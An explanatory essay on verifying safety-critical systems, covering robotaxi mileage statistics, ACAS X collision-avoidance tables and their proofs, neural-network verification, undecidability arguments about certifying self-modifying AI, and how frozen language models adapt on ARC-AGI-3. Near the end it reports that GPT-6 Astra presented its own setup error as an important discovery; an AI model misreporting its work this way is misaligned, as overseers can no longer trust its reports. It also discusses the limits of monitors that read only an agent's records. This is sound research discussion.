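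A self-driving car can be much safer than human drivers without having a complete specification. Human drivers don't have one either. Traffic law covers the common cases and requires people to drive with due care, which leaves them to work out the rest. Waymo's cars make mistakes that few people would, such as waiting for advice at a dark junction, but they avoid the drunkenness, speeding and inattention behind many human crashes.

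### How many miles are enough

Engineers who aim for a low enough rate of harm have to measure that rate, which takes a very long time when the harm is rare. Suppose crashes of some kind happen independently at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if a fleet drives n miles without such a crash, its engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

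Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in the year they used. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years. If one death occurs, the 3 becomes about 4.7 and the fleet would have to drive 435 million miles.

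Waymo's 127 million miles are less than half of what the calculation requires. Even with no deaths, they would show only that the death rate is below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human average. The evidence about injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. If human drivers have a particular kind of crash once every million miles, 3 million miles without one is enough to show a lower rate.

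The calculation also assumes that the same driver covers all the miles. Suppose a company's fleet drives 10 million miles a month and gets new software every month. Each version drives at most 10 million miles, and a month without a death shows only that that version's death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, which is more than 27 times the human average. Strictly speaking, the count has to start again after every change, as with the reviews of acne prescriptions.

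Engineers still use the miles driven by the old version. They can run the new version on recordings of those drives and look at every case in which it would have acted differently. If it differs only near school buses, the old record is still good evidence about motorways. This argument is persuasive for a change to one rule but weaker for a retrained neural network, which may respond slightly differently everywhere. The recordings also cover only situations that have already happened.

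Sifakis says that monthly software updates, such as Tesla's, violate standards for critical systems, which he says allow no changes after a product goes on sale. He overstates the rule, since manufacturers can change aircraft software with fresh approval, but the conflict he describes is real. A company with an incomplete specification needs to fix each gap it discovers, and each fix weakens the statistical evidence meant to make up for the incompleteness.

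### How to tell whether a specification is complete

A specification that ends with "in all other cases, stop" has a response to every situation, but stopping isn't always right. The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, while the cars in the San Francisco power failure did harm by not moving. This default really completes a specification only where stopping is always safe, as it is for many factory machines but not for an aircraft in flight.

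A better test is whether anything could happen that the specification's own terms can't describe. Nothing can in checkers, because anything outside the rules isn't checkers, and the same is true of sorting a list or multiplying two numbers. For a level crossing, the terms "train" and "approach" can't describe a lorry on the crossing, so the specification is complete only on the assumption that the road is clear. Engineers can write down that assumption and make somebody else responsible for keeping it true, for instance with barriers and an obstacle detector. On city streets, nobody can list or enforce all the assumptions a specification would need.

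Some situations also lack a clear standard for whether a response was right. The rules of chess determine who won, but careful judges may disagree about whether a car was right to cross a solid line to get around a fallen tree, since that depends on what else was on the road and on what people think is reasonable. Where they disagree, the specification has not settled the right response, and adding entries to the table won't settle it.

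In domains less closed than checkers but less open than a street, past cases give a rough measure of how complete a specification is. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If a company sorts 10,000 emergency stops by cause and finds 50 causes that occurred only once, about 1 in 200 of the next stops should have a cause that isn't on the list. If the figure falls towards zero over the years, as one would expect at level crossings, the list is probably close to complete for the conditions in which the company collected it. If the figure stays steady however many cases come in, adding more entries won't complete the specification. The estimate depends on how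 finely the analysts divide the causes, and it doesn't predict what will happen when the surroundings change.

ISO 21448 makes a similar distinction. It isn't meant for existing functions, such as airbags, that engineers already have well-established and trusted methods of checking. A robotaxi has to deal with whatever it meets on the road, which is a broader job than an airbag controller's.

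## What can be proved about a fixed system

A level-crossing controller with eight readings and one stick relay has 16 cases. An engineer can read them all and confirm that the controller never stays silent while a train approaches, which amounts to a proof that holds until somebody changes the controller. Larger machines have too many cases to read, and the right response in each case is often hard to determine. Aviation engineers faced both difficulties with ACAS X, a system for preventing mid-air collisions that gets its advice from a real lookup table.

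### How a computer fills in the table

Large passenger aircraft carry an older system called TCAS, which instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers wrote its logic as a large collection of rules that did not allow for everything pilots do. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS instructed one crew to climb and another to descend. The first crew descended because an air traffic controller had told them to. The rules did not let TCAS reverse its instruction to the second crew, and the aircraft collided.

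The FAA started ACAS X as a replacement for TCAS. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that the designers give a computer a model of how aircraft are likely to move, including how late pilots may respond. They also set a large penalty for a near-collision, a small one for an alert, and another for reversing an earlier instruction. The computer then finds the advice with the lowest expected penalty in every state, so the designers do not write rules for when to climb.

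A toy version shows the method. Two aircraft are about to pass each other, and they collide if they are at the same height level when they pass. Without an alert, the pilot's aircraft stays at its level with probability 0.8 and drifts up or down one level with probability 0.1 each. After a climb alert, it rises one level with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays at its level. A descend alert works the same way in the opposite direction. The penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 1 for each alert.

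The computer starts one step before the aircraft pass. If they are level, silence carries an 80% chance of collision, so its expected penalty is 800. A climb alert has an expected penalty of 1 plus 10% of 1,000, or 101. A descend alert also comes to 101, so the computer breaks the tie by storing "climb", along with that penalty. Once it has done this for every height, it moves back a step and repeats the calculation, using the stored penalty for each state the aircraft could reach next. At the heights shown here, the penalty for descending is never lower than for climbing, and the reverse is true below the other aircraft.

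| Levels above the other aircraft | One step before passing | Two steps before passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Silence 800, climb 101 | Silence 81, climb 12 |
| 1 | Silence 100, climb 1 | Silence 10.9, climb 1.1 |
| 2 | Silence 0, climb 1 | Silence 0.1, climb 1 |

The finished table lists a climb in the first two rows and no advisory in the third. This method, dynamic programming, resembles the way researchers solved checkers, except that it averages over chance events instead of searching for the opponent's best reply. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the real calculation may need 10 million states. There are more possible flight paths than particles in the universe, but the computer never lists them, because each stored value already accounts for everything that could follow. The full calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

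In flight, the system takes new sensor readings every second. Because sensors are imperfect, it estimates the probability of each possible state, looks up the scores for those states and chooses the action with the best average score, weighted by probability. If the aircraft's state falls between the table's grid points, it interpolates between the scores of the neighbouring points.

In simulations, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that ACAS X cut the risk of collision by 47% compared with TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. A table is also convenient to approve and update, since manufacturers can load a new one without changing any code.

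### Checking 648 billion entries

A table that performs well on average may still give dangerous advice in some states. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) looked for such states in a development version of the system. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

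The analysts began with the physics of flight, without using the table. Suppose the instruction is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more. The weakest response that still complies is to accelerate upwards at a quarter of the strength of gravity until the aircraft reaches that rate, and then hold it. A pilot who responds more strongly will be higher at every moment. So if the other aircraft always stays more than 100 feet below this minimum path, or more than 500 feet to the side, no permitted response can lead to a near-collision. The analysts turned this reasoning into a formula for each instruction, each covering infinitely many flight paths, and proved the formulas correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof.

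They could then test each entry in the table with simple arithmetic. The grid combines seven quantities, such as distance, relative height and the previous instruction, and has 187 × 37 × 101 × 25 × 25 × 45 × 33 points, or about 648.6 billion. If pilots took three seconds to respond, 97.7% of the points were either safe or ones where no instruction could help. At the other 2.3%, about 15.2 billion points, the table's advice was unsafe under the analysts' model although a safe instruction existed.

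In one of these states, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute. The other aircraft is 1,200 feet above it, descending at the same rate, and they will pass in about 22 seconds. If both hold their rates, each moves about 1,110 feet and they pass more than 1,000 feet apart. But the table's instruction is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys at once, the aircraft levels off about 155 feet above its starting height. The other aircraft descends to about 89 feet above that height, so they pass only 66 feet apart vertically. Jeannin and colleagues traced the error mainly to the table's method of estimating horizontal timing, and the designers began correcting it.

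The figure of 15 billion overstates the danger. The analysts assumed that the pilot would follow the first instruction forever, but ACAS X can revise its advice every second and sometimes delays a disruptive alert by design. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) counted only the states in which a later correction might come too late. It found between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how pilots were assumed to respond. Some of these may be harmless too, because the formulas guarantee safety where they hold but don't show that a near-collision will follow where they fail.

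Checking every grid point took 480 processor cores about eight days, yet Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test and not a verification, because they did not check the blended scores between the points. For example, "climb" might score 10 at one point and 0 at its neighbour, "descend" 0 and 10, and "level off" 6 at both. Halfway between, "climb" and "descend" each score 5 and "level off" still scores 6, so the system advises levelling off, even though that is not the best action at either point. Checking only the table's entries would miss this advice.

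### Correct for the wrong model

The table had an entry for every grid point, and nothing in the analysis suggests that the computer made an arithmetic error. The bad entries came from the problem it was given to solve. In the toy version, suppose the designers are so worried about annoying pilots that they raise the cost of an alert from 1 to 150. One level above the other aircraft and one step before passing, silence still costs 100 but a climb alert now costs 150, so the table's entry is silence, despite a 10% chance of a collision. If the designers leave the alert at 1 but forget that aircraft drift, the calculated cost of silence in that state is zero, and the advice is equally bad. All these tables are complete, and each is the best possible table for its own model and costs.

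A less serious version of this happened in the real project. Aircraft often land side by side on parallel runways. The designers left such approaches out of the model because they carry little risk unless someone makes an error. ACAS X then issued 38% more alerts than TCAS in those encounters. Kochenderfer and colleagues found this by replaying realistic flights, which tests the model as well as the table.

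The safety proofs also depend on a model. Jeannin and colleagues assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) relaxes the straight-line assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may do anything within certain limits, even by mistake. It proves that, under stated conditions, the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near-collision. It still limits how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, since nobody can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) points out that the earlier ACAS X models all rely on how the analysts defined the region in which an instruction is safe.

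A proof of this kind is still a big improvement on an unexamined table. The designers' model contains probabilities and penalties that reasonable people could set differently, while the analysts' model consists mostly of the laws of motion and a few stated limits, such as pilots responding within three seconds. Those limits are much easier to debate than the correctness of 648 billion table entries.

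### From a table to neural networks

A drone version of the system, ACAS Xu, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its tables took up about 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for the certified computers on aircraft, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the scores. Each network has about 13,300 adjustable numbers, and all 45 together need about 2.4 megabytes, roughly an eight-hundredth of the space. As with square roots, the entries follow a pattern that a short calculation can capture.

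The networks only approximate the table, so they may recommend a different turn from the table's when two scores are close. An inspector also can't read them row by row. Engineers can test billions of inputs, but not every value in between.

*Reluplex* (2017) presents a way to prove that a neural network has a given property for all inputs in a range. It applies to networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. An engineer describes the network as a set of equations, adds the opposite of the property and uses a solver to check whether all of it can be true at once. Any solution is an input that breaks the property, and if there is no solution, the property holds throughout the range.

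Take a tiny network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), and suppose the property is that its output never exceeds 1. Each ReLU has two cases, which makes four combinations:

| x | x − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | 0 |
| Zero or more | Negative | x, which is below 1 |
| Zero or more | Zero or more | x − (x − 1) = 1 |
| Negative | Zero or more | No such x exists |

No case allows an output above 1, so the property holds for every number, including the infinitely many that nobody could test. But each additional ReLU doubles the number of combinations, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it has 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. The Reluplex solver lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to. It could analyse networks ten times larger than earlier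 tools could handle, and its developers tested it on the ACAS Xu prototype.

An ACAS Xu property might be that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. A proof of that rules out one kind of bad advice, but it doesn't show that the turn the network recommends will avoid the intruder, because the equations describe the network and leave out how aircraft move. The equations also assume exact arithmetic, while the onboard computer rounds its numbers.

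*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, but it still cites the success with ACAS Xu as evidence that the technique could work on real systems. Other tools calculate upper and lower limits for each layer's output. They can handle much larger networks, but usually for narrower properties. A typical one is that a network's label for a particular photograph stays the same if every pixel changes by less than 1%.

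Such a property is narrow partly because larger networks are harder to analyse, and partly because broader properties are hard to specify. The inputs to an ACAS Xu network are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write "close and straight ahead" as limits on a few numbers. A camera's inputs are pixels, and no one has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Without one, even a solver with unlimited computing power could not prove that a network recognises pedestrians.

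### When proofs become cheap

Ordinary software is easier to specify in some respects, but proofs about it have taken a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published by Anthropic on 22 October 2026, reports that in a project with a partner called Theorem, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first found and patched bugs, so those proofs apply to the repaired code.

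People can trust a proof of this kind without trusting Claude, because a separate program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. They still have to read the statement being proved, because the proof establishes nothing else. For example, one of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

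A proof about a fixed program guarantees only what its statement covers. Suppose a function copies a message into a reserved area of memory, and there is a proof that, in a single-threaded program, it never writes outside that area for messages of up to 64 bytes. There are about 10^154 messages of exactly 64 bytes, so the proof covers far more cases than any test could. But a function that ignored the message and filled the area with zeros would satisfy the same statement, because the statement doesn't require correct copying. The proof also doesn't cover longer messages. If the function counts bytes with a counter that returns to 0 after 255, it could work for every short message and fail at 256 bytes. Nor does the proof cover programs in which two threads change the same memory at once, a common source of bugs.

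The project is impressive despite these limits. Memory errors cause many serious security holes, and "never touch memory outside the reserved area" means much the same thing in every library, so someone can state the property once and reuse it 123 times. But they would have to define a property such as "give good advice to pilots" separately for each system, using a model of the pilots.

When proofs take less work, specification takes up a larger share of the effort. Suppose a company needs 100 hours to specify what its program must do and 10,000 hours to prove that the program does it. The specification is about 1% of the effort. If AI reduces the proof to 10 hours, the specification is about 91%. A similar shift had begun in collision avoidance before the recent models. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the earlier ACAS X proof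 needed hundreds of hours of human work, and automates the derivation of an explicit formula for the safe region. Someone still has to choose the size of the zone that counts as a near-collision and the limits on what pilots do.

An AI model could help write specifications too, but then people would have to check that it hasn't chosen a statement that is merely easy to prove. They can reasonably be expected to check a one-line statement, but checking a description of good driving would bring back all the difficulties of completeness that proof was supposed to avoid.

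### What no method can do for every program

Even if proofs were easy to produce, no universal checker could take any program and always report correctly whether it is safe. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it concerns what programs do rather than how they are written. No method can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

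No checker can determine for every program whether it will ever open a certain valve. If one could, an engineer could take any program P and write a new program that runs P in isolation and opens the valve if P finishes. Checking the new program would then show whether P ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for all programs.

Rice's theorem applies to a checker that must accept every program, including ones with unlimited memory that run forever, and must always give the right answer. It does not rule out checking a particular program. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" clearly never opens the valve. Several papers from 2026 use the theorem to argue that general AI systems cannot be certified, and their conclusions depend on how many of the theorem's conditions hold for a real system.

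In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines general intelligence as good performance over a stated range of tasks, within a stated budget of computing time, memory and other resources. Majumdar then uses Rice's theorem to conclude that no procedure can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is generally intelligent. But the budget undermines this argument, because if an agent must stop within a fixed time, an evaluator can run it on each task until the time is up. With finitely many tasks, this would in principle settle the question. An infinite range of tasks might make the question undecidable, but showing this would take a separate argument about agents with limited resources.

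*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) concedes that exhaustive search can certify any one fixed, finite system, but argues that no method can certify a property across all possible finite hardware configurations. This is correct and follows from Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, but an authority that approves a collision-avoidance computer needs to know only about the equipment submitted for approval.

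Gumbau Mezquita answers that a general AI would rewrite itself and so might turn into any of those configurations. The paper proves that, for certain ways of self-modifying, no algorithm can always determine in advance whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. It concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

That conclusion is too broad. The proof assumes an update rule that turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one, and engineers can choose rules that never do so. For example, the simple roll controller for a damaged aircraft keeps changing its gain, yet its error provably shrinks across a wide range of damage. A program could also install a new version of itself only after a proof checker had accepted a proof that the new version was safe. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as sacrifices of generality,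 and they are, because the program would have to reject some safe improvements that it couldn't prove safe. Many people would accept that limitation in an aircraft or a power station.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, are the most careful about scope. They imagine an AI system that simulates a program in the background and switches to a different goal if the program ever finishes. Anyone who could always tell whether such systems would keep their goals forever could also solve Turing's halting problem. In their supplement, they note that a simulation can check any fixed period, and that the theorem does not cover restricted classes of system or verifiers that may decline to answer. In the main text, they nevertheless infer that oversight has to continue during operation because complete certification in advance is impossible. This doesn't follow for a system designed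 to be checkable, and they also say that checks during use can fall almost to zero for tasks such as compiling code or checking proofs.

### Verifiers that may say "don't know"

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a verifier that can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", because it can avoid ever being wrong by answering "don't know" in hard cases. Its value depends on how often it gives a definite answer, since a verifier that always answered "don't know" would also never be wrong.

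An authority can refuse to approve anything the verifier can't confirm, which gives developers a reason to write programs that are easy to verify, for example by limiting how many times a loop can repeat. Jeannin and colleagues remark that industrial systems are rarely designed for verification. ACAS X wasn't, and the analysts had to invent a separate description of safe flight before they could say much about its table. The theorems are a good reason not to expect a checker that works on whatever developers submit, but they don't imply that nothing can pass.

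Gumbau Mezquita gives chess as an example of a finite system that is too big to check, and argues that for some specifications no method can avoid this problem if a standard conjecture about computing is true. This limit applies to the worst cases, but the formulas for safe flight cover infinitely many paths because the laws of motion have a simple structure. Engineers who want a proof have to look for similar structure or build it in.

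Li and colleagues also describe a limit that does not depend on size or on programs that run forever. Suppose an AI agent has to update a particular online service but can reach it only through a nickname that someone else controls. If the nickname can point to a wrong service that sends the same replies, the agent's records will be identical whichever service it updated. No monitor that reads only those records can distinguish the two cases, however powerful it is. Li and colleagues show that the only remedy is outside information, such as an authenticated identity for the service.

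The limit applies even to the crossing controller with 16 cases. An engineer can prove that it responds to every reading as specified, but no proof can enable it to distinguish a clear road from a stalled lorry when both produce the same reading.

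## Whether a frozen AI model is pre-specified or adaptive

An engineer can check the crossing controller once and rely on the result. Aviation regulators hope for something similar from a trained network if its developers freeze its weights, the internal numbers that training sets. EASA calls such models "frozen" and the FAA calls them "learned AI". Frozen weights mean fixed behaviour for a network that reports whether a camera image shows a runway and retains nothing between images. But the responses of a language model that works on a task for hours also depend on everything that has happened during the task. EASA has put off its rules for generative AI, so it hasn't yet had to decide how to treat such a system.

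### How fixed weights produce changing conduct

A language model takes a context, which is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the context and runs the model again. When the model controls an agent, the context also includes what the agent has observed and the results of its actions. The model's weights stay the same, but the context changes at every step.

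The weights therefore fix a policy, and a fixed policy can include exploring. Suppose a robot visits buildings where one of four buttons opens the door, and which one works varies by building. Its rule is to press the lowest-numbered button it hasn't tried in that building until the door opens, then keep using the button that worked. Where button 3 works, the robot presses 1, 2, 3, 3, 3. Where button 1 works, it presses 1 every time. The same rule lets the robot adapt its behaviour to each building without being told which button is right.

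A frozen language model differs little from the learner in the proof that every learner has a table. That learner responds with f(θt), and each input changes its parameters θt. A frozen model with weights w responds with f(w, ct), and each input lengthens its context ct. Earlier inputs therefore affect the model's responses through its context, as they affect the learner's through its parameters.

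Pythia-12B, a small language model by today's standards, reads up to 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,688, so it has about 10^9,635 possible full contexts. Freezing the weights does not reduce that number, which weakens the argument that freezing a learner leaves only one setting to check.

The robot's designer at least wrote its rule for exploring, but nobody wrote one for a language model. Its ways of exploring emerged as training adjusted billions of weights to improve its predictions and its results on practice tasks. The model's behaviour can be repeatable without being pre-specified, because the weights determine every response it will give, but its designers have considered hardly any of those responses.

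A frozen model can give different replies to the same prompt. The software that runs it normally picks tokens partly at random, and replies can vary even with this randomness turned off, because the way a server groups users' requests can affect how it rounds numbers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different replies. When they rewrote the calculations so that grouping made no difference, all 1,000 replies were identical.

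### Games with no instructions

The best evidence that frozen models can adapt comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, designed it as a successor to his ARC puzzles. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how the games work. Each turn, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid with cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win.

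Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the basics, and the later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers leave out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players can't rely on cultural knowledge. They also check that the games differ. They consider two games too similar if one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also have a program play at random for up to a million moves, and it must not beat any level after the first.

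The score depends on how many actions the player takes. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions for each level among those who finished it. An AI system gets 100% if it completes every level of every game without exceeding that median. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, so a system can think as long as it likes, but trying every option lowers its score. The measure thus follows Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

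Official scores come from games the foundation doesn't publish. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score at launch as 0.51%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%. The later scores in the table come from Zeng and colleagues (July), ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September) and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026, for the results the foundation released on 4 December).

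| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Developer's own context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With OpenAI's context management, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its notes show that it was working out how the games operate. In one game, it invented a shorthand for extending and retracting parts and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where the first number in each pair identifies a part by its colour. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write and run its own programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat,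 one for moving patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. The agent tests ideas about a game in short bursts of moves, then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. The paper states that the agent learns about the test games only through those files and its context, without new weights. This learning is adaptive capability, because the model's developers couldn't have stored the right moves for games they had never seen.

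One of Frieder's entries replaces its weights with another set after six hours. A clock triggers the change, and neither set is trained on the test games, so the whole entry still follows one fixed policy.

### The same weights in different software

The large gaps between the last two columns of the table come from how the software handles the model's history. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's own system also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses old material when the context gets long.

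OpenAI had found the same effect with the previous model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

Zeng and colleagues went further with the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Their software makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. On the published games, the model's score rose from 13.33% to 95.35% without any change to its weights. Some of the increase came from replaying games that had gone badly and keeping the better score, but a second attempt can hardly account for most of it.

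An authority that approved GPT-5.6 Sol after testing it in the standard set-up would have had a very poor idea of what the same weights could do in other software. Changing even one setting can greatly affect performance. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with its reasoning effort set to "max" and 17.5% with it set to "low". To freeze behaviour in any useful sense, engineers have to freeze the settings, the tools and the rules for handling memory as well as the weights.

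### How new the games were

A sceptic could say that the games were new examples of a familiar kind. The foundation itself raises this problem about its earlier puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on them, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' standard code for colours, in which 3 means green, although the prompt didn't mention the code. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions, so that few test puzzles differ much from the practice ones.

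Developers could prepare for ARC-AGI-3 in the same way by generating games in its format. ARC Prize (2026) maintains that nobody can memorise the games, because the test set is hidden. This prevents developers from storing the answers, but they could still practise on similar games. The set used for commercial models is only "semi-private", since testing a model on a company's servers means sending the games to those servers.

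The competition entries are less open to the second doubt, because Frieder's ran without internet access and all the winning systems can run offline. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. A prize-winning paper by Alexis Fox and co-authors described an agent that can use code to search a record of everything it has seen and done. Practice may explain why such agents explore well, but they still have to discover the rules of a new game while playing it. In Chollet's terms, the results show real generalisation to new games and, less certainly, to new kinds of task.

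ARC Prize also cautions that the games give players feedback that real work often lacks. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and each has definite rules and a definite way to win. A player who forms a wrong idea therefore soon finds out.

Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens. This left 22% of the runs without an answer, which GPT-6 Astra reported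 as an important discovery about the models instead of a mistake in its own set-up.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments.

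The same generation of models can therefore learn the rules of an unfamiliar game faster than most people and still misread a failed experiment. The difference seems to depend on how clearly the environment shows that something has gone wrong. This is a concern for safety because a robotaxi that has made a bad choice may drive on without any sign of it, whereas a game level doesn't end until the player has met the goal.

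### Whether the model is a table in disguise

Some people would say a frozen model is effectively a lookup table, however well it performs. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2026) uses a version of this idea to argue that today's language models are not conscious.

Hoel starts from the way a scientist would test a theory of consciousness, by comparing what it predicts from a system's inner workings with what an observer infers from the system's behaviour. Suppose two chips multiply single digits, one by looking up 100 stored products and the other by shifting and adding. A theory on which consciousness depends on how much information flows between a system's parts gives different predictions for the two chips. But their outputs are the same, so an observer has the same evidence about both, and the theory must be wrong about at least one of them. A theory based only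 on outputs avoids this problem, but Hoel calls it trivial because its predictions restate the evidence, so no experiment could contradict it.

He then argues that a static language model always has an equivalent lookup table, and that no testable, non-trivial theory could imply that the table is conscious. Because the model is so close to the table, he concludes that no such theory could imply that the model is conscious either. He thinks a theory based on continual learning avoids this problem, since a static substitute can't keep matching a system that goes on learning.

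The last step depends on the kind of table, because a table indexed by a learner's whole history can match the learner's behaviour. An argument that applies to tables but not to learners must therefore exclude such tables for some other reason. If the reason is that they would be impossibly large, the argument wouldn't apply to language models either, because a table matching a language model would also be impossibly large.

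The example of the two chips comes from a critical essay by julianrdcosta, *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, which calculates the size of the table for Pythia-12B. The calculation goes as follows:

1. There are 50,688 choices for each of 2,048 tokens, which makes 50,688^2,048 inputs, or about 4.4 × 10^9,635.
2. For each input, the model outputs a score for each of the 50,688 possible next tokens.
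3. At 8 bytes a score, the table needs 50,688^2,049 × 8 bytes, or about 1.8 × 10^9,641.

The arithmetic is right. Storing only the best next token, at 2 bytes a row, would make the table about 200,000 times smaller, but it would still take up about 9 × 10^9,635 bytes. The model takes up about 40 gigabytes. Even if the observable universe held as many bits as Shieber allowed, it could hold a table of next tokens only for contexts of up to 38 tokens, or about two sentences.

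The essay argues that the table can't be built, so nobody can observe it and there is no behaviour to compare with the model's. In a comment on the essay, Hoel replies that his substitutes don't have to be physically possible. He says that if physicists could describe a machine that would refute general relativity, they wouldn't feel safe just because it was too big to build. He adds that the table is only the simplest of several substitutes, which also include the shortest program that does what the model does.

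Hoel is right on the first point, since people can know what a table would print without building it. His second point also answers the objection from size well, because the shortest program can't be longer than the model. But that program is a less convincing example of something plainly unconscious, because nobody knows what it would look like inside.

One of the essay's conclusions holds despite the reply. Anything that produces a language model's outputs in the real world must have a complicated internal structure, because the lookup table can't exist there. Shieber argued the same about machines that pass the Turing test. It doesn't follow that the structure is conscious, despite the essay's title.

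Having an equivalent lookup table doesn't show whether a model is adaptive, because systems that learn have one too. Hoel also suggests that language models' trouble with novelty is connected to their lack of continual learning. Later ARC-AGI-3 scores count against this as a general explanation, because models learned the rules of new games without any change to their weights.

### How much a model can memorise

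Whether models mostly retrieve stored answers in practice is a separate question. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models can store by training them on random strings. These contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As the amount of data grew, the models reached a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight. On ordinary text, the models memorised examples until they neared this limit, then began to rely more on general patterns.

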